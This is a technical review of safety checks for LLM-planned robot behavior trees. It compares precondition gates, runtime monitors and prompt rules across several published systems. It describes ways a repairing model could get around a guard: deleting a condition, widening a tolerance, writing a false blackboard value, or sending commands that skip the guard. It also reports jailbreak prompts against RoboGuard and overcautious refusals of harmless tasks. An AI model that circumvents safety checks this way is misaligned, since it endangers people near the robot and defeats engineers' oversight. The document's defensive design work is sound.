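A model can include the arm check and still write it incorrectly. In the simulated robot's contract, a condition compares a blackboard entry with a value, and the model sets whether each sequence has memory. The model could correctly place "arm stowed?" before "navigate" but turn on memory for that sequence. The gate would accept the tree, but the robot would not check the arm again during the drive.

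Engineers could extend the gate to reject any tree in which "navigate" lacks a repeated test of the arm. Giunchiglia, Colledanchise and colleagues developed a check for unmet preconditions that is fast enough to run on every new tree, but it requires a list of each skill's preconditions. Once engineers have written that list, the robot can also test the preconditions itself.

Salfity and colleagues also gave the models ten requests that no available skill could fulfil, so the models should have refused them all. In simulation, Sonnet refused seven and Gemma five, and on the Panther both refused seven. In most other cases, the model wrote a valid tree for something similar. When asked to call the elevator, for instance, it made the robot drive somewhere and wait. The same could happen with a condition. If a person adds "but only if the cup is cold" and the robot can't measure temperature,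 the model might leave the condition out or replace it with one the robot can check.

### Detecting failures before and during the run

Izzo, Bardaro and Matteucci (2026), in *BTGenBot-2*, trained a much smaller, 1-billion-parameter model to write behavior trees on an ordinary graphics card. They added two failure detectors. The first, like the gate above, rejects a tree with a faulty format or an unknown skill, and the model writes a new one.

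The second detector works while the robot runs. When a skill or condition returns failure, the software records where in the tree this happened and what the blackboard contained. If a recovery built into the tree, such as a retry or a fallback, works, the software does nothing more. Otherwise it prompts the model for a new subtree, checks it with the first detector and replaces the old one with it.

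The researchers built a benchmark of 52 simulated tasks and also tried the detectors on a general-purpose model:

| Model | Example tree in the prompt | Tasks completed without detectors | With detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| BTGenBot-2 | none | 44 | 47 |
| BTGenBot-2 | one | 48 | 51 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | none | 34 | 40 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | one | 44 | 46 |

A single repair was nearly always enough. On two real robots, the detectors raised the result on the easy tasks from 17 of 18 to 18 of 18, with up to three candidate trees per task. The benchmark did not test the two detectors separately. Two of the 52 trees that BTGenBot-2 generated without an example had faulty XML, so correcting the format may explain up to two of the three tasks it gained.

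*CommandSwarm* (Majeed and Majid, 2026) adds an earlier check. The system controls a simulated swarm of robots by voice or text. It translates the command into English, and a classifier rejects unsafe commands before the language model writes a tree. A parser then rejects trees that are malformed or contain nodes outside a permitted list.

They measured how many trees the parser accepted, using 50 test commands and a model with 10 billion parameters:

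| Example trees in the prompt | Before training on 2,063 examples | After training |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0% | 72% |
| one | 86% | 92% |
| two | 94% | 98% |

The command filter was not evaluated separately, so these figures don't measure how many unsafe commands it would catch. The filter also runs too early to test a precondition. For example, "Drive to the kitchen" is safe only when the arm is folded, but the filter checks only the command, not the arm's position.

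### When the model also writes the code behind the conditions

In these systems, the model arranges skills that engineers have programmed. In *Declarative Reactive Robot Behaviors from Imperative Language Models*, Berenz, Kim and Schölkopf (2026) let a coding agent write the skills and conditions as well. The agent, Claude Code with Opus 4.6, programmed the humanoid robot Pepper in two layers. A short script in the Playful language specifies which action the robot should take under which condition, and runs as a behavior tree. Python modules underneath read the sensors, evaluate the conditions and move the robot.

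The agent first programmed a "greeter", which looks for people, approaches them and waves but never goes too far from its post. It then programmed a "guardian", which patrols a place and politely keeps people away from it. In early trials the agent tended to put decisions into the Python code, probably because language models have seen far more step-by-step programs than scripts of this kind. The programs worked, but a person who read only the script couldn't tell what the robot would do.

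An expert therefore wrote general guidelines for the agent. One requires safety constraints to be visible in the script and not hidden in Python. Another requires that a reader can understand the whole behavior without opening the Python code. The researchers then counted the conditions, priorities and similar elements in each layer:

| | With guidelines | Without guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Logical elements in the script | 76 | 40 |
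| Logical elements in Python | 19 | 41 |
| Ratio of script to Python | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Share of the guardian's Python code reused from the greeter | 61% | 15% |

Both versions controlled the robot successfully, so testing the robot's behavior would not have revealed the difference. The difference matters to a reviewer who wants to confirm that the greeter stays near its post, because if that rule is in the script, the reviewer has only one short file to check.

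Even with the guidelines, 19 elements stayed in Python, and 11 of them were conditions that affect behavior. The count does not separate safety constraints from other conditions. The guidelines are just text that the agent reads, and no program rejects a script that hides a constraint. The study covered two simple behaviors on one robot and did not test whether users could understand the scripts. Even a clear script contains only the name of a condition, so a reviewer who sees "arm stowed" still has to check the Python code that compares the joint angles.

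### The model proposes and a planner builds

Styrud, Iovino and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Behavior Tree Expansion with LLMs for Robotic Manipulation*, give the model a smaller role, which is to translate an instruction into goal conditions. A conventional planner then builds the tree by backward chaining from a table of skills. The planner adds a skill's listed preconditions wherever it uses that skill, so the model can't omit them.

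A 2023 version of GPT-4 found the correct goals for all easy and medium instructions in a set of 100 from a café, and for 97% of the hard ones. Short descriptions of the available conditions helped the model distinguish "active", for an appliance that is switched on, from "on", for an object that lies on top of another. Without the descriptions, accuracy on hard instructions fell to 88.5%.

The model has a second task when the table itself is incomplete. In one example, the robot has to put a blue cube on a green one, but a red cube is lying on the blue one:

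1. The skill "grasp blue cube" fails with the message "No collision free path found".
2. The software sends the model this message, a description of the scene and a list of conditions that the robot can evaluate.
3. The model replies that nothing may be on top of the blue cube.
4. The software makes this the first precondition of the grasp, and the planner adds steps that lift the red cube off.
5. The robot now has the red cube in its gripper, so the existing precondition "gripper empty" fails, and the planner adds a step that puts the cube down.

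The new precondition stays in the tree, so the robot can handle the same problem later without asking the model. The researchers tried ten scenarios with missing preconditions and ran each ten times. The model solved all of them, including these four:

| Error message | Precondition that was missing |
|---|---|
| No collision-free path found | the centrifuge is open |
| No collision-free path found | the cup is the right way up |
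| Torque limit exceeded | the cupboard is unlocked |
| The floor is not clean after sweeping | the robot is holding the mop |

The same message about a blocked path had a different cause in each of four scenarios, so the model could not have found the answers from the message alone. The researchers also demonstrated the method on a two-armed ABB YuMi robot. Their tests had at most a few dozen objects and conditions, so they don't show how well the method works with thousands.

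The method depends on error messages, so it misses safety conditions that the robot can break without a skill failing. If the arm jams in a door frame, the model may well propose the condition "arm stowed", but only after the robot has hit the frame. The system can also check for errors in a simulator before the real run. The simulator in these experiments did not model physics and just moved objects to their new positions, so an engineer would need one that includes the arm and the door frames to catch this collision.

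The model can also fill in missing parameters, but these too need external limits. It set the speed to 0.6 metres per second for fetching a pillow and 1.5 for fetching a first-aid kit to stop bleeding. The higher speed suits the emergency, but a robot that brakes at 1 metre per second squared needs 1.13 metres to stop instead of 0.18.

Styrud and colleagues list formal verification of the finished tree as an optional step that could become mandatory in safety-critical uses. The engineer has to supply any safety rule to be verified. If the tree were checked only against the preconditions in the table, it would pass even when a condition was missing from both.

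### Engineers fix the conditions inside each skill

In the third arrangement, an engineer builds the precondition into the skill, and the model sees only the skill's name and parameters:

```
Navigate (the skill that the model can call)
    Reactive sequence
        Arm stowed?
        Drive to the target
```

Suppose the arm is extended at the start, and compare this skill with one that leaves the check to the model's plan:

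| The model's plan | The plan has to contain the check, and the model omits it | The check is inside "navigate" |
|---|---|---|
| stow arm, navigate | the robot drives with its arm folded | the same |
| navigate | the robot drives with its arm out | the skill refuses to start |
| stow arm, navigate, reach for the cup, navigate | the second drive starts with the arm out | the second drive refuses to start |

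The precondition applies in any plan because every drive is a call to "navigate" and every call runs the test, regardless of how many skills the plan contains, what order they come in or which model wrote it. The engineer has to review one skill instead of every tree a model might produce. This holds as long as the test is correct, the model has no other way to move the base, and no argument of the skill can switch the test off. If a plan starts "navigate" and "reach for the cup" at the same time, the arm skill also needs its own "base still?" condition.

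*Ros2_lingua*, a post on the ROS developers' forum, presents a prototype of this arrangement for ROS 2. Each program on the robot registers its skills with their preconditions and postconditions. If the model generates a command for a humanoid that is not yet balanced to walk to a table, a planner inserts the skill "stabilize robot" before the walk. One developer wrote the software and states in another post, *ros2_lingua*, that it has so far run only on a mock robot and has no formal benchmarks.

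It can be hard to tell from a system's behavior which part of it applies a condition. *Interpretable Robot Control via Structured Behavior Trees and Large Language Models* (Chekam, Pastor-Martinez and colleagues, 2025) combined GPT-4o with a fixed behavior tree on a small drone and a four-legged robot, with an average success rate of about 94% across all the scenarios. When a user asked for a flip while the drone was on the ground, the drone stayed there and the system explained why. When the battery was also low, the system gave both reasons. But the prompt also contained behavioral constraints, so the refusals may have come partly from the model. An engineer can check this by sending the flip command directly to the skill, without the model.

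### When the robot does not know whether a condition holds

A strict precondition slows a robot down if the robot has to measure something before every step. Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics*, reduce this delay for a simulated lunar rover. Engineers fix the preconditions of each action, and the software records each one as true, false or unknown. Only measurements can change these values. If the model writes that a storage slot contains a spare part, the value stays "unknown" until a sensor confirms it.

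The software then treats two kinds of action differently:

| The least favourable precondition is ... | Action that the rover can undo | Action that it cannot undo |
|---|---|---|
| true | start | start |
| unknown | start | measure first |
| false | do not start | do not start |

In the main example, a module in a power unit has failed. The only good replacements are in another unit that is still switched on. Pulling one out permanently damages its connector, so the rover needs permission from Earth, which takes about five minutes. While it waits, the rover can remove the failed module, because it could put that one back.

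Huang, Wei and colleagues proved that the rover never starts an irreversible action with a false precondition, no matter what the planner proposes. The proof assumes that conclusive measurements are correct and that the engineers described each action's effects correctly. In 21,000 simulated trials with correct measurements, the rover took no hazardous action. Under a comparison rule that let every action run on assumptions, it took a hazardous action in 7% of these trials. These trials used a conventional search planner, but the rover also took no hazardous action in 58 runs of the full simulation with a foundation model as planner.

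The flexible rule also saved time. Its median run took 1.10 times as long as the fastest run on the same mission, compared with 1.50 times for a rule that confirmed every precondition before every action.

The kitchen robot can't use the distinction unchanged. A drive counts as reversible because the robot can drive back, so the rule would let it start while the arm's position is unknown. The rule is safe on the rover because the researchers assume that a reversible action with a false precondition stops without changing anything. But the kitchen robot doesn't stop by itself when it drives with its arm extended, and it can't undo a collision. An engineer should therefore require a confirmed "true" for every condition that prevents damage, and allow assumptions only where a mistake would only waste time.

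### What a rejection should tell the planner

If a skill refuses to start, the model has to find another way, and the word "failed" gives it little help. *CAPE* (2022) already tested several kinds of feedback after an unmet precondition, from a mere report on whether the step had succeeded to an explicit statement of the cause. For the kitchen robot, an explicit rejection could look like this:

```
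rejected:         navigate(kitchen)
type:             precondition false
condition:        arm stowed
measured:         shoulder 0.90 rad from the stowed pose, limit 0.05
robot has moved:  no
can be fixed by:  stow_arm
```

The type matters most because it determines whether the model should send the same call again:

| Type of rejection | Example | Sensible next step |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty call | the model misspelled a parameter | correct the call and resend it |
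| Precondition false | the arm is extended | run "stow arm", then resend |
| Precondition unknown | the joint data is two seconds old | wait or measure again |
| Safety stop active | a person has pressed the emergency stop | wait until a person releases it |
| No such skill | the robot can't call an elevator | tell the user |

A system that confuses these types of error can reject a corrected action or approve one that will fail again. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) uses a second model to review each proposed action. Its instructions say that it must approve a repeated action if the first attempt had only a syntax error that the planner has since corrected, but may reject the repetition if the earlier error was real, such as a failed precondition.

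In a similar case, another developer asked in the forum discussion of *Ros2_lingua* what happens when the robot's own safety system has locked the motors. At that time the software did not detect the lock, so the planner received only a report of a failed step. One option was to remove the locked skills from the list, but then the planner would receive "capability not found" and might search for a different way to move. The developer preferred to add a "safety_ok" precondition that would report to the planner that a safety lock is blocking the skill.

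A rejection should also come directly from the program that tested the condition. If a language model summarises the rejection first, the summary may leave out the measured value or the fact that the robot has already moved.

### How replanning can loop

The model may not act on a clear rejection. In tests by Cardenas and colleagues, it kept repeating rejected commands. The skill's check keeps the robot safe during such a loop, but the robot makes no progress on the task and drains its battery.

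If "navigate" fails because a person is standing in the way, the same call can be correct ten seconds later, so forbidding repeats would be too strict. The software can instead store the value of the failed condition and, until that value changes, answer repeated calls immediately without starting the skill.

Some loops contain no repeated rejection. Suppose an engineer has defined "arm folded" as the STOWED pose only, and the robot can't enter that pose while it holds a box. The robot puts the box down, folds its arm and drives to the kitchen. It arrives without the box, so it drives back and picks it up, but then it can't drive, and the cycle repeats. Most of these calls succeed, so a limit on identical failures may never take effect, and only a limit on the whole task stops the robot.

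*DiMuRe* (2026), a recovery system for robot tasks, calls its model-based planner at most once, for up to 32 planning rounds. Each plan fragment may contain up to 12 physical commands. The planner may start only if at least 80 steps remain in the robot's budget, and each new round requires 40.

The lunar rover also keeps a list of failed assumptions. If it reaches for a spare part that is not there, it puts the assumption "the part is in this slot" on the list and does not act on it again without measuring. Huang, Wei and colleagues proved that, with a planner that always finds a plan when there is one, and if every action works and gives a clear result, the rover finishes or stops after at most

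N = 4P + 2S + C + 2

rounds of planning. P is the number of facts the software tracks, S the number of sensing actions and C the number of outside changes during the run. The power missions have 355 facts, so the first term alone is 1,420. This shows that the rover can't loop forever, but nobody would want to wait for 1,420 replies from a language model. A real model may also overlook a plan that exists. The researchers therefore set a separate limit on the number of planner calls, which does not affect the safety proof.

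When the robot reaches a limit, it needs a defined way to stop. The rover can end in what Huang, Wei and colleagues call a certified hold. This identifies the blocked action and means that no safe procedure based on measurements could carry it out during the rest of the mission, for example because permission from Earth was refused. A kitchen robot that has only used up its attempts hasn't shown that no such procedure exists, but it can stop with its arm folded and report that "navigate" failed because "stow arm" failed three times.

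Ideally, the software would find a safe alternative itself. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) found that none of the enforcement systems it covered replaces the faulty part of a plan with steps that meet all safety rules and still lead to the goal. Almost all block the action, log it or abort the task, and one replaces only the call that broke the rule. Backward chaining can fill part of this gap on a robot, because the planner can insert a missing "stow arm" action without querying the language model.

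### Who may change a condition

A model that repairs a behavior tree can also weaken it by removing a precondition. Suppose "arm stowed?" fails during a run with BTGenBot-2 and the software asks the model for a new subtree. The model could add "stow arm" or leave the condition out. Both subtrees have the correct format and use only permitted nodes, so both pass the first detector. The subtree without the condition may finish the task sooner. The model could produce it simply because it was given a report of a failing node and asked to make the tree work.

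Deleting the condition is only the most visible way around it. A model with enough access could also:

- widen the tolerance for "arm stowed" from 0.05 to 0.5 radians
- write "arm_stowed = true" to the blackboard
- send a velocity command that does not go through "navigate"
- change the Python code that compares the joint angles.

In BehaviorTree.CPP, a model that writes the tree could use an `_onSuccess` script to set the blackboard entry "arm_stowed" to true after any skill, even if the arm isn't stowed. The gate should reject scripts that write to safety entries, or the condition should get its value from a program the tree can't influence.

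Salfity and colleagues prevent some of these changes by letting their agent use the robot's skills but not modify the skills' code. Huang, Wei and colleagues go further and keep the planner's claims out of the stored facts. But Berenz and colleagues' agent writes both the script and the Python code, so either a person has to review both or a separate program has to enforce the safety rules.

A model can still help improve conditions, as Styrud and colleagues' system shows. The system adds preconditions but never removes them, so a wrong suggestion cannot make a skill start in a situation where it previously would not have. However, the planner may add actions to satisfy the new condition, such as unlocking a cupboard, and those actions need preconditions of their own. Adding a precondition is dangerous when the skill makes the robot safe. If a model made a known position a precondition of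 "stop", the robot could no longer stop when it was lost.

These differences suggest the following division of rights:

| Change | Who should make it |
|---|---|
| Choose a skill and its arguments | the model |
| Add a precondition to an ordinary skill | the model, if the new tree passes the gate |
| Add a precondition to "stop", "land" or "stow arm" | an engineer |
| Remove or loosen a safety condition | an engineer |
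| Set the value of a predicate | only the program that reads the sensors |
| Change the code of a predicate or a guard | an engineer |

The operating system can enforce most of this if the guard runs as a separate program under its own user account and the model's tools can't write to the guard's files and settings. Telling the model in the prompt not to change them would leave its tools' write access in place.

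Sometimes the model will correctly identify a faulty condition, for example by proposing that the CARRY pose also count as folded. But it would have the same incentive to explain away a correct rejection, and the guard can't distinguish the two cases. The model should therefore send its proposal to an engineer, who can add the CARRY pose, check that the lidar has a clear view with a box in the gripper, and repeat the test in which the arm unfolds during a drive.

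## Enforced checks and prompt rules compared

If a language model can't change the guard, an engineer can state exactly what the guard guarantees and under which conditions. A rule in the prompt gives no such guarantee, but it can prevent accidents that engineers didn't anticipate.

### What an enforced check guarantees

For the kitchen robot, no drive starts with the arm extended, provided that:

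- every drive request passes through the gate, which is whatever condition node, monitor or safety executive can block it
- the predicate "arm folded" is true only when the real arm is folded
- the gate contains the rule that a drive requires a folded arm, and blocks the drive if it can't reach a verdict.

None of these conditions involves the planner, so the guarantee still holds if the model or prompt changes. Each condition can also be checked separately. The launch files show where requests go, a test can compare the predicate with the measured pose, and a reviewer can read the rule.

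Each condition can fail, too. A goal sent from a terminal may bypass the gate, a predicate may pass falsely, or nobody may have written a rule for the hazard. If these failures affect the shares b, f and m of all dangerous calls, then

share of dangerous calls that start ≤ b + f + m

With illustrative values of 0.1%, 0.1% and 5%, up to 5.2% of dangerous calls start. An engineer can measure b and f on the robot, but m is harder to find because it includes hazards that nobody has thought of and so nobody tests.

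### What a prompt rule offers

A rule in the prompt makes the model less likely to propose a dangerous call, but only tests can show how much less likely. If a model obeys the rule in all 100 independent tests, its real violation rate could still be almost 3%, at 95% confidence. The result applies only to the tested model, wording and kind of situation. The ROSClaw study showed that models with the same instructions can differ widely.

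A prompt rule can cover situations that nobody has listed. "Do not damage anything" applies to a phone held over a bowl of water, even if no engineer has written a predicate for phones or bowls, because the model draws on what it has learned about both. The rule needs no sensor or code, and anyone can read and change it.

Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues tested this approach at Google DeepMind with hundreds of robot constitutions in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025). A robot constitution is a list of rules in ordinary language that developers put at the start of the model's prompt. The researchers used the ASIMOV benchmark, which they built from edited photographs of homes and offices, hospital injury reports and ethical dilemmas. The model judges whether an instruction is undesirable in a given situation and is scored on how often it agrees with people.

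The best result for written rules came from the injury reports. A short constitution generated entirely from the photographs raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's agreement with human labels from 89.7% to 94.7%. The rules therefore helped in situations they were not written for, which a gate with a fixed list of predicates can't do. The gain is small, since people had labelled only 163 of these instructions and it amounts to about eight of them. Without a constitution, the model also had a slightly different task, judging whether an instruction was undesirable rather than whether it broke the rules.

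The choice of words made a difference that would have been hard to predict. These are results for the same model on the whole benchmark:

| Rules in the prompt | Characters | Agreement with people | Agreement with reversed values |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% |
| Asimov's three laws, amended ten times | 1,101 | 81.5% | 54.0% |
| A rule about what a good person would do, amended once | 929 | 88.8% | 61.3% |
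| 128 generated rules | 12,520 | 85.6% | 63.4% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% |

In each amendment, a language model invents a case that breaks a rule and rewrites the rule to cover it. Amendment improved the generated rules but made Asimov's laws less effective, so an engineer who clarifies a prompt rule has to retest it.

For the last column, the researchers told the model to treat good as bad while still following its constitution. Long, specific constitutions held up best. A model can apply "do not exit the fenced area" without any idea of what is good, but how it applies "act like a good person" depends entirely on its values. Ordinary code can also check the fence rule, so the rules that work most reliably in a prompt are often ones that code could check instead.

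Common sense can also fail by blocking harmless actions. In a live demonstration, the model refused to let a person cut a banana because its constitution protected fragile items. Sermanet and colleagues conclude that no perfect constitution exists, and they do not intend theirs for uses that require safety guarantees.

### When the prompt states the robot's limits

Preconditions often concern the limits of a particular robot. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) tests such limits in ASIMOV-2.0, the second version of the benchmark. One instruction allows the robot to lift up to 10 kilograms with one arm and up to 20 with both, and forbids anything heavier. The model is given a picture and has to point to the objects it may lift. Pointing to a forbidden object counts as a violation.

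Across 164 pairs of pictures and limits, the violation rates of the GPT, Claude and Gemini models ranged from 38.6% to 75%. The largest models were good at recognizing general dangers, identifying the most likely injury from written descriptions in 92.3% of cases on average. They were much worse at applying one robot's limits to pictures, especially limits on what its gripper could hold.

Some of these errors come from perception, because a picture does not show an object's weight. A check enforced in code would also need a load sensor or a list of known weights. The folded-arm case is easier because software can give the model the result of the joint-angle check as text.

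Jindal and colleagues trained a robotics model on 200 examples in which it listed every object and marked each as permitted or forbidden before answering, which reduced its violation rate below that of all the other models. Higher reasoning effort also reduced violations, particularly in the smaller models, although the GPT models did not always improve between medium and high effort.

These models date from 2025, and newer ones do better. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that Google's latest robot planning model is significantly better at following safety instructions and noticing people. The model stopped a humanoid when a person came near and resumed work once the area was clear.

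*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduces another benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, which measures whether a planning model refuses unsafe tool calls, recognises impossible tasks and asks a person for help when it is unsure. The models that Salfity and colleagues tested were weak on impossible tasks. Google combines such training and testing with traditional physical safety measures. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing deployed robots, calls ASIMOV-Agentic "necessary but insufficient" because it tests a model's behavior but does not certify the whole robot or determine what that robot may do at a particular site.

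Current models still cause harm without external checks on their actions. *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gave six models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, control of a robot arm in 92 simulated and 13 physical tasks. Harm rates, which counted both actual harm and dangerous acts such as carrying a knife over someone's hand, ranged from 9.06% to 76.92%. Claude Opus 5.5 dropped a phone into water, and GPT-6 Astra carried a cup of milk over a power strip.

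Some models became overly cautious when a real person was present, although they had carried out similar tasks in simulation without difficulty. Tests in simulation may therefore overestimate or underestimate how cautious a model will be in a real kitchen.

### Safety Chip: the same rules as text and as formulas

Yang, Raman and colleagues, in *Plug in the Safety Chip*, made a direct comparison in 2024. They gave GPT-4 household tasks with rules such as "You must close the fridge if you have ever opened it". In one version, the rules were part of the prompt. In the other, a monitor enforced them:

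1. A person writes each rule in English.
2. GPT-4 translates it into LTL, and an expert checks the formula.
3. Software turns the formulas into an automaton, which follows the robot's state.
4. If the next action would break a rule, the monitor blocks it.
5. GPT-4 receives an explanation of the violation and proposes another action.

The simulated part used 20 tasks, each with up to five rules. In one set of runs, the rules concerned only the order in which the robot visited rooms. In the other, they also concerned objects:

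| Version | Rooms: tasks completed | Rooms: runs without a violation | Objects: tasks completed | Objects: runs without a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 90% | 38% | 94% | 30% |
| Rules as text | 100% | 56% | 100% | 56% |
| Rules as text, reworded by experts | 100% | 54% | 96% | 62% |
| Monitor, unchecked formulas | 76% | 84% | 88% | 94% |
| Monitor, checked formulas | 98% | 100% | 98% | 100% |

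More precise wording hardly helped, so ambiguity was not the main reason the model broke the text rules. Enforcement worked the same way in both monitor rows, but mistranslated formulas let some violations through and blocked harmless actions, which reduced the number of completed tasks.

The researchers then used a four-legged Spot robot with up to ten rules per task. With text rules, 34% of runs were free of violations, compared with 100% with the monitor, and both versions completed 98% of tasks. With text rules, 75% of runs were safe when there were fewer than five rules, but none were safe when there were more than five. When a task contradicted the rules, the model with text rules still attempted it, while the monitor stopped the robot.

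The monitor's 100% result partly follows from the design, because the same automaton defined violations and blocked them. Yang and colleagues also assumed correct truth values, which the simulator supplied, and excluded mechanical failures. The more informative results are that enforcement barely reduced task completion and that the text rules failed so often. GPT-4 is now an old model, so its failure rates do not describe current planners.

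### RoboGuard: rules that depend on the scene

A fixed formula can't refer to a person who has just walked in, so *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) generates formulas for each scene. Its system, RoboGuard, starts with general rules such as "do not physically harm anyone". A language model separate from the planner takes these rules and a map of the robot's surroundings, then writes LTL formulas. It doesn't receive the user's request, so a malicious user can't easily influence the formulas.

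In one scene with a person, a drill and a doorway, the model wrote three formulas. The robot must never go to the person, must never inspect the drill and, if it goes to the doorway, must eventually leave. The first formula is

□¬goto(person_1)

An automaton then checks the planner's proposal against all the formulas. RoboGuard is meant to preserve as much of the proposal as safety allows. The published algorithm returns the original plan if it satisfies the formulas, and otherwise returns the safety specification instead.

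Ravichandran and colleagues guarantee only that the result is safe "as determined by the safety specifications", whatever the planner proposes. If the generated formulas omit the person, the guarantee does not protect that person.

The researchers tested seven kinds of harmful behavior, such as colliding with someone or blocking an emergency exit, with GPT-4o as the planner. Asked directly, GPT-4o produced unsafe plans in only 1.25% of cases. Prompts designed to overcome its refusals raised the rate to 92.3%, and RoboGuard reduced it to 2.3%. In 35 attempts with a real wheeled robot, similar prompts succeeded every time without RoboGuard and never with it. RoboGuard still allowed all ten safe tasks. It did somewhat worse against a tester who knew its internal state, with 5.2% unsafe plans.

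Another experiment traces the remaining errors to the formulas. The model that writes them normally first explains how each rule applies to the scene. With that step, 4.3% of harmful requests succeeded. Without it, 12.8% did, rising to 25.7% when the model's outputs were also made more random. The automaton was the same each time, so the extra failures came from worse formulas. In the scene with the drill, the formula written without explanations left out the person and banned the doorway altogether.

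RoboGuard also needs a correct map. In one run, the user told the robot to find a person and collide with them. The map contained no person at first, so RoboGuard let the robot explore. It blocked the approach as soon as the robot detected someone. If the detector had missed the person, RoboGuard would have had no formula covering them.

Long instructions cause further omissions. *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (Taheri, Taban and colleagues, 2026) tests systems on instructions that hide a dangerous step among harmless ones. In one example, RoboGuard accepted an instruction that left an oven on with its door open. Another system, SafePlan, rejected the whole instruction, including the harmless request to put an oven mitt on the counter.

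Their own system, RuleGraph, removes the dangerous part of an instruction and plans the rest. Code simulates each plan and checks the preconditions of its actions, such as whether the robot's hands are free before it grabs something. A language model then checks whether the plan obeys the safety rules. This model is not given the planner's justification, so a persuasive one can't influence it. On 97 long instructions, no harmful request succeeded and the robot completed 83.51% of the legitimate tasks.

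RuleGraph discards a rule if enforcing it would make a legitimate part of the task impossible, which would be risky for a precondition. If "drive to the kitchen" counted as legitimate and the arm was stuck unfolded, RuleGraph could discard "arm folded" just when the rule is needed. An engineer should exempt fixed preconditions from this step.

### SafeGate: a decision before the plan

RoboGuard checks a plan after the planner has written it. In *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues also add a decision before planning. In their SafeGate system, a language model searches each command for physical, psychological and operational hazards, and for dangers that may arise after the task. It considers the command alone, then the surroundings, then the person receiving help. It also lists missing information, such as what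 a bottle contains.

Software then matches each hazard to a template that people have written, which contains conditions for preventing it. Ordinary code applies the following rules in order and stops at the first that fits:

| Finding | Decision |
|---|---|
| A severe hazard that no condition can prevent | reject |
| A severe hazard that may or may not be preventable | ask the user |
| A hazard without a template | wait until somebody adds a template |
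| Critical information is missing | ask the user |
| The model is unsure whether a critical hazard exists | ask the user |
| None of these | authorise |

For an authorised command, SafeGate compiles the conditions into a task safety contract made up of guards (preconditions of particular actions), invariants, and abort conditions that stop the robot. The kitchen robot's contract could contain the guard "arm folded before navigate" and the invariant "arm folded while driving".

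The contract begins as a prompt-level rule because the planner receives it as text. Code then simulates the plan and checks every condition. If the planner can't repair a faulty plan within a set number of attempts, SafeGate rejects the command. During the run, a monitor checks guards before each action, invariants after it, and abort conditions both times. A violation stops the robot permanently, and the planner can't restart it.

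Checking only at these times leaves a gap during long actions. If a drive is one action, the monitor tests the invariant only after the drive ends, so the robot still needs a reactive sequence or a lower-level monitor to check it during the drive.

Obi and colleagues tested the decision step on 230 commands, of which 83 were safe, 100 unsafe and the rest ambiguous. They compared SafeGate with RoboGuard, with SELP, a planner that translates commands into LTL, and with two language models that judged the commands from a prompt:

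| System | Safe commands accepted, of 83 | Unsafe commands accepted, of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 77 | 0 |
| GPT-4o with a prompt | 43 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt | 10 | 0 |
| SELP | 71 | 26 |
| RoboGuard | 62 | 39 |

The prompted models were as safe as SafeGate on this test but accepted far fewer safe commands. GPT-4o held up almost half of them, mostly by asking questions, even about simple requests to fetch a towel. On the ambiguous commands, where a question was the right response, GPT-4o asked one in 91.3% of cases and SafeGate in only 28.3%.

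RoboGuard's 39% and its own 2.3% come from tests that used different hazards. A system can enforce its rules well and still do badly on a test whose hazards those rules do not cover. SafeGate could have the same problem on other tests, since its developers also assembled the benchmark. Zero errors in 100 commands are compatible with a true error rate of almost 3%, just as they are for a prompt rule.

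In 30 simulated scenarios, all hazardous, SafeGate blocked every command and RoboGuard allowed 28. A system that refused every command would also have scored perfectly. SELP allowed all ten commands that lacked important information. The trials on a real robot covered the contracts and the monitor, but the researchers describe the results without giving success rates or the number of trials. SafeGate's decisions on commands are therefore its best-measured part, while the contracts and monitor, which are closest to a skill precondition, have the least evidence.

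### Enforcement without completeness

All these systems combine a language model with ordinary software. In LEASH, which Zhu and colleagues built to reduce the harm in their tests, a model even makes the final judgment. This decision model examines the camera images and returns, instead of free text, a score from 0 to 1 for how safe the next step is. Code blocks the step unless the score exceeds a threshold. Separate gates check the task, each action and critical moments such as opening the gripper. The gates use the same written policy as the planner.

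| System | Where the rule comes from | What evaluates it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Chip | a person writes it, GPT-4 translates it and an expert checks it | an automaton |
| RoboGuard | a language model derives it from general rules and a map | an automaton |
| SafeGate | a language model finds the hazard, and a human-written template supplies the condition | ordinary code |
| RuleGraph | a language model derives it from six general principles | a language model |
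| LEASH | people write a policy in ordinary language | a decision model |

LEASH reduced harm for all six planners, and four of them caused no harm in the 13 physical tasks. It could have kept the phone out of the water without a rule about phones. However, although the planner must always pass the gate, the gate's verdicts are reliable only to a measured degree. GPT-6 Luna needed about 20 seconds per verdict, so the researchers use faster, specialised models.

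When an automaton or ordinary code evaluates the rules, their enforcement is guaranteed, but the set of rules may still be incomplete. SafeGate is the clearest example, because it authorises any command for which the language model identifies no problem. If the model fails to identify the risk of an extended arm hitting a door frame, the contract contains no guard against it for the monitor to enforce. Engineers can avoid this for known preconditions by building them into the skill, so that generated rules add to the fixed ones and never replace them.

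A prompt rule can reduce the remaining risk. Suppose there are 1,000 situations in which a skill call would be dangerous. A model with a good prompt avoids the call in 80% of them, and a gate stops all but 5.2% of dangerous calls, as in the earlier example:

| Protection | Dangerous starts |
|---|---|
| Prompt rule only | 200 |
| Gate only | 52 |
| Both, if their errors are independent | about 10 |
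| Both, if the model misses every hazard without a rule | about 50 |

The prompt is most useful if the model recognises hazards the engineers overlooked. A high score on familiar hazards, which the gate already covers, doesn't show that the model will recognise overlooked ones.

### Does safety need three layers?

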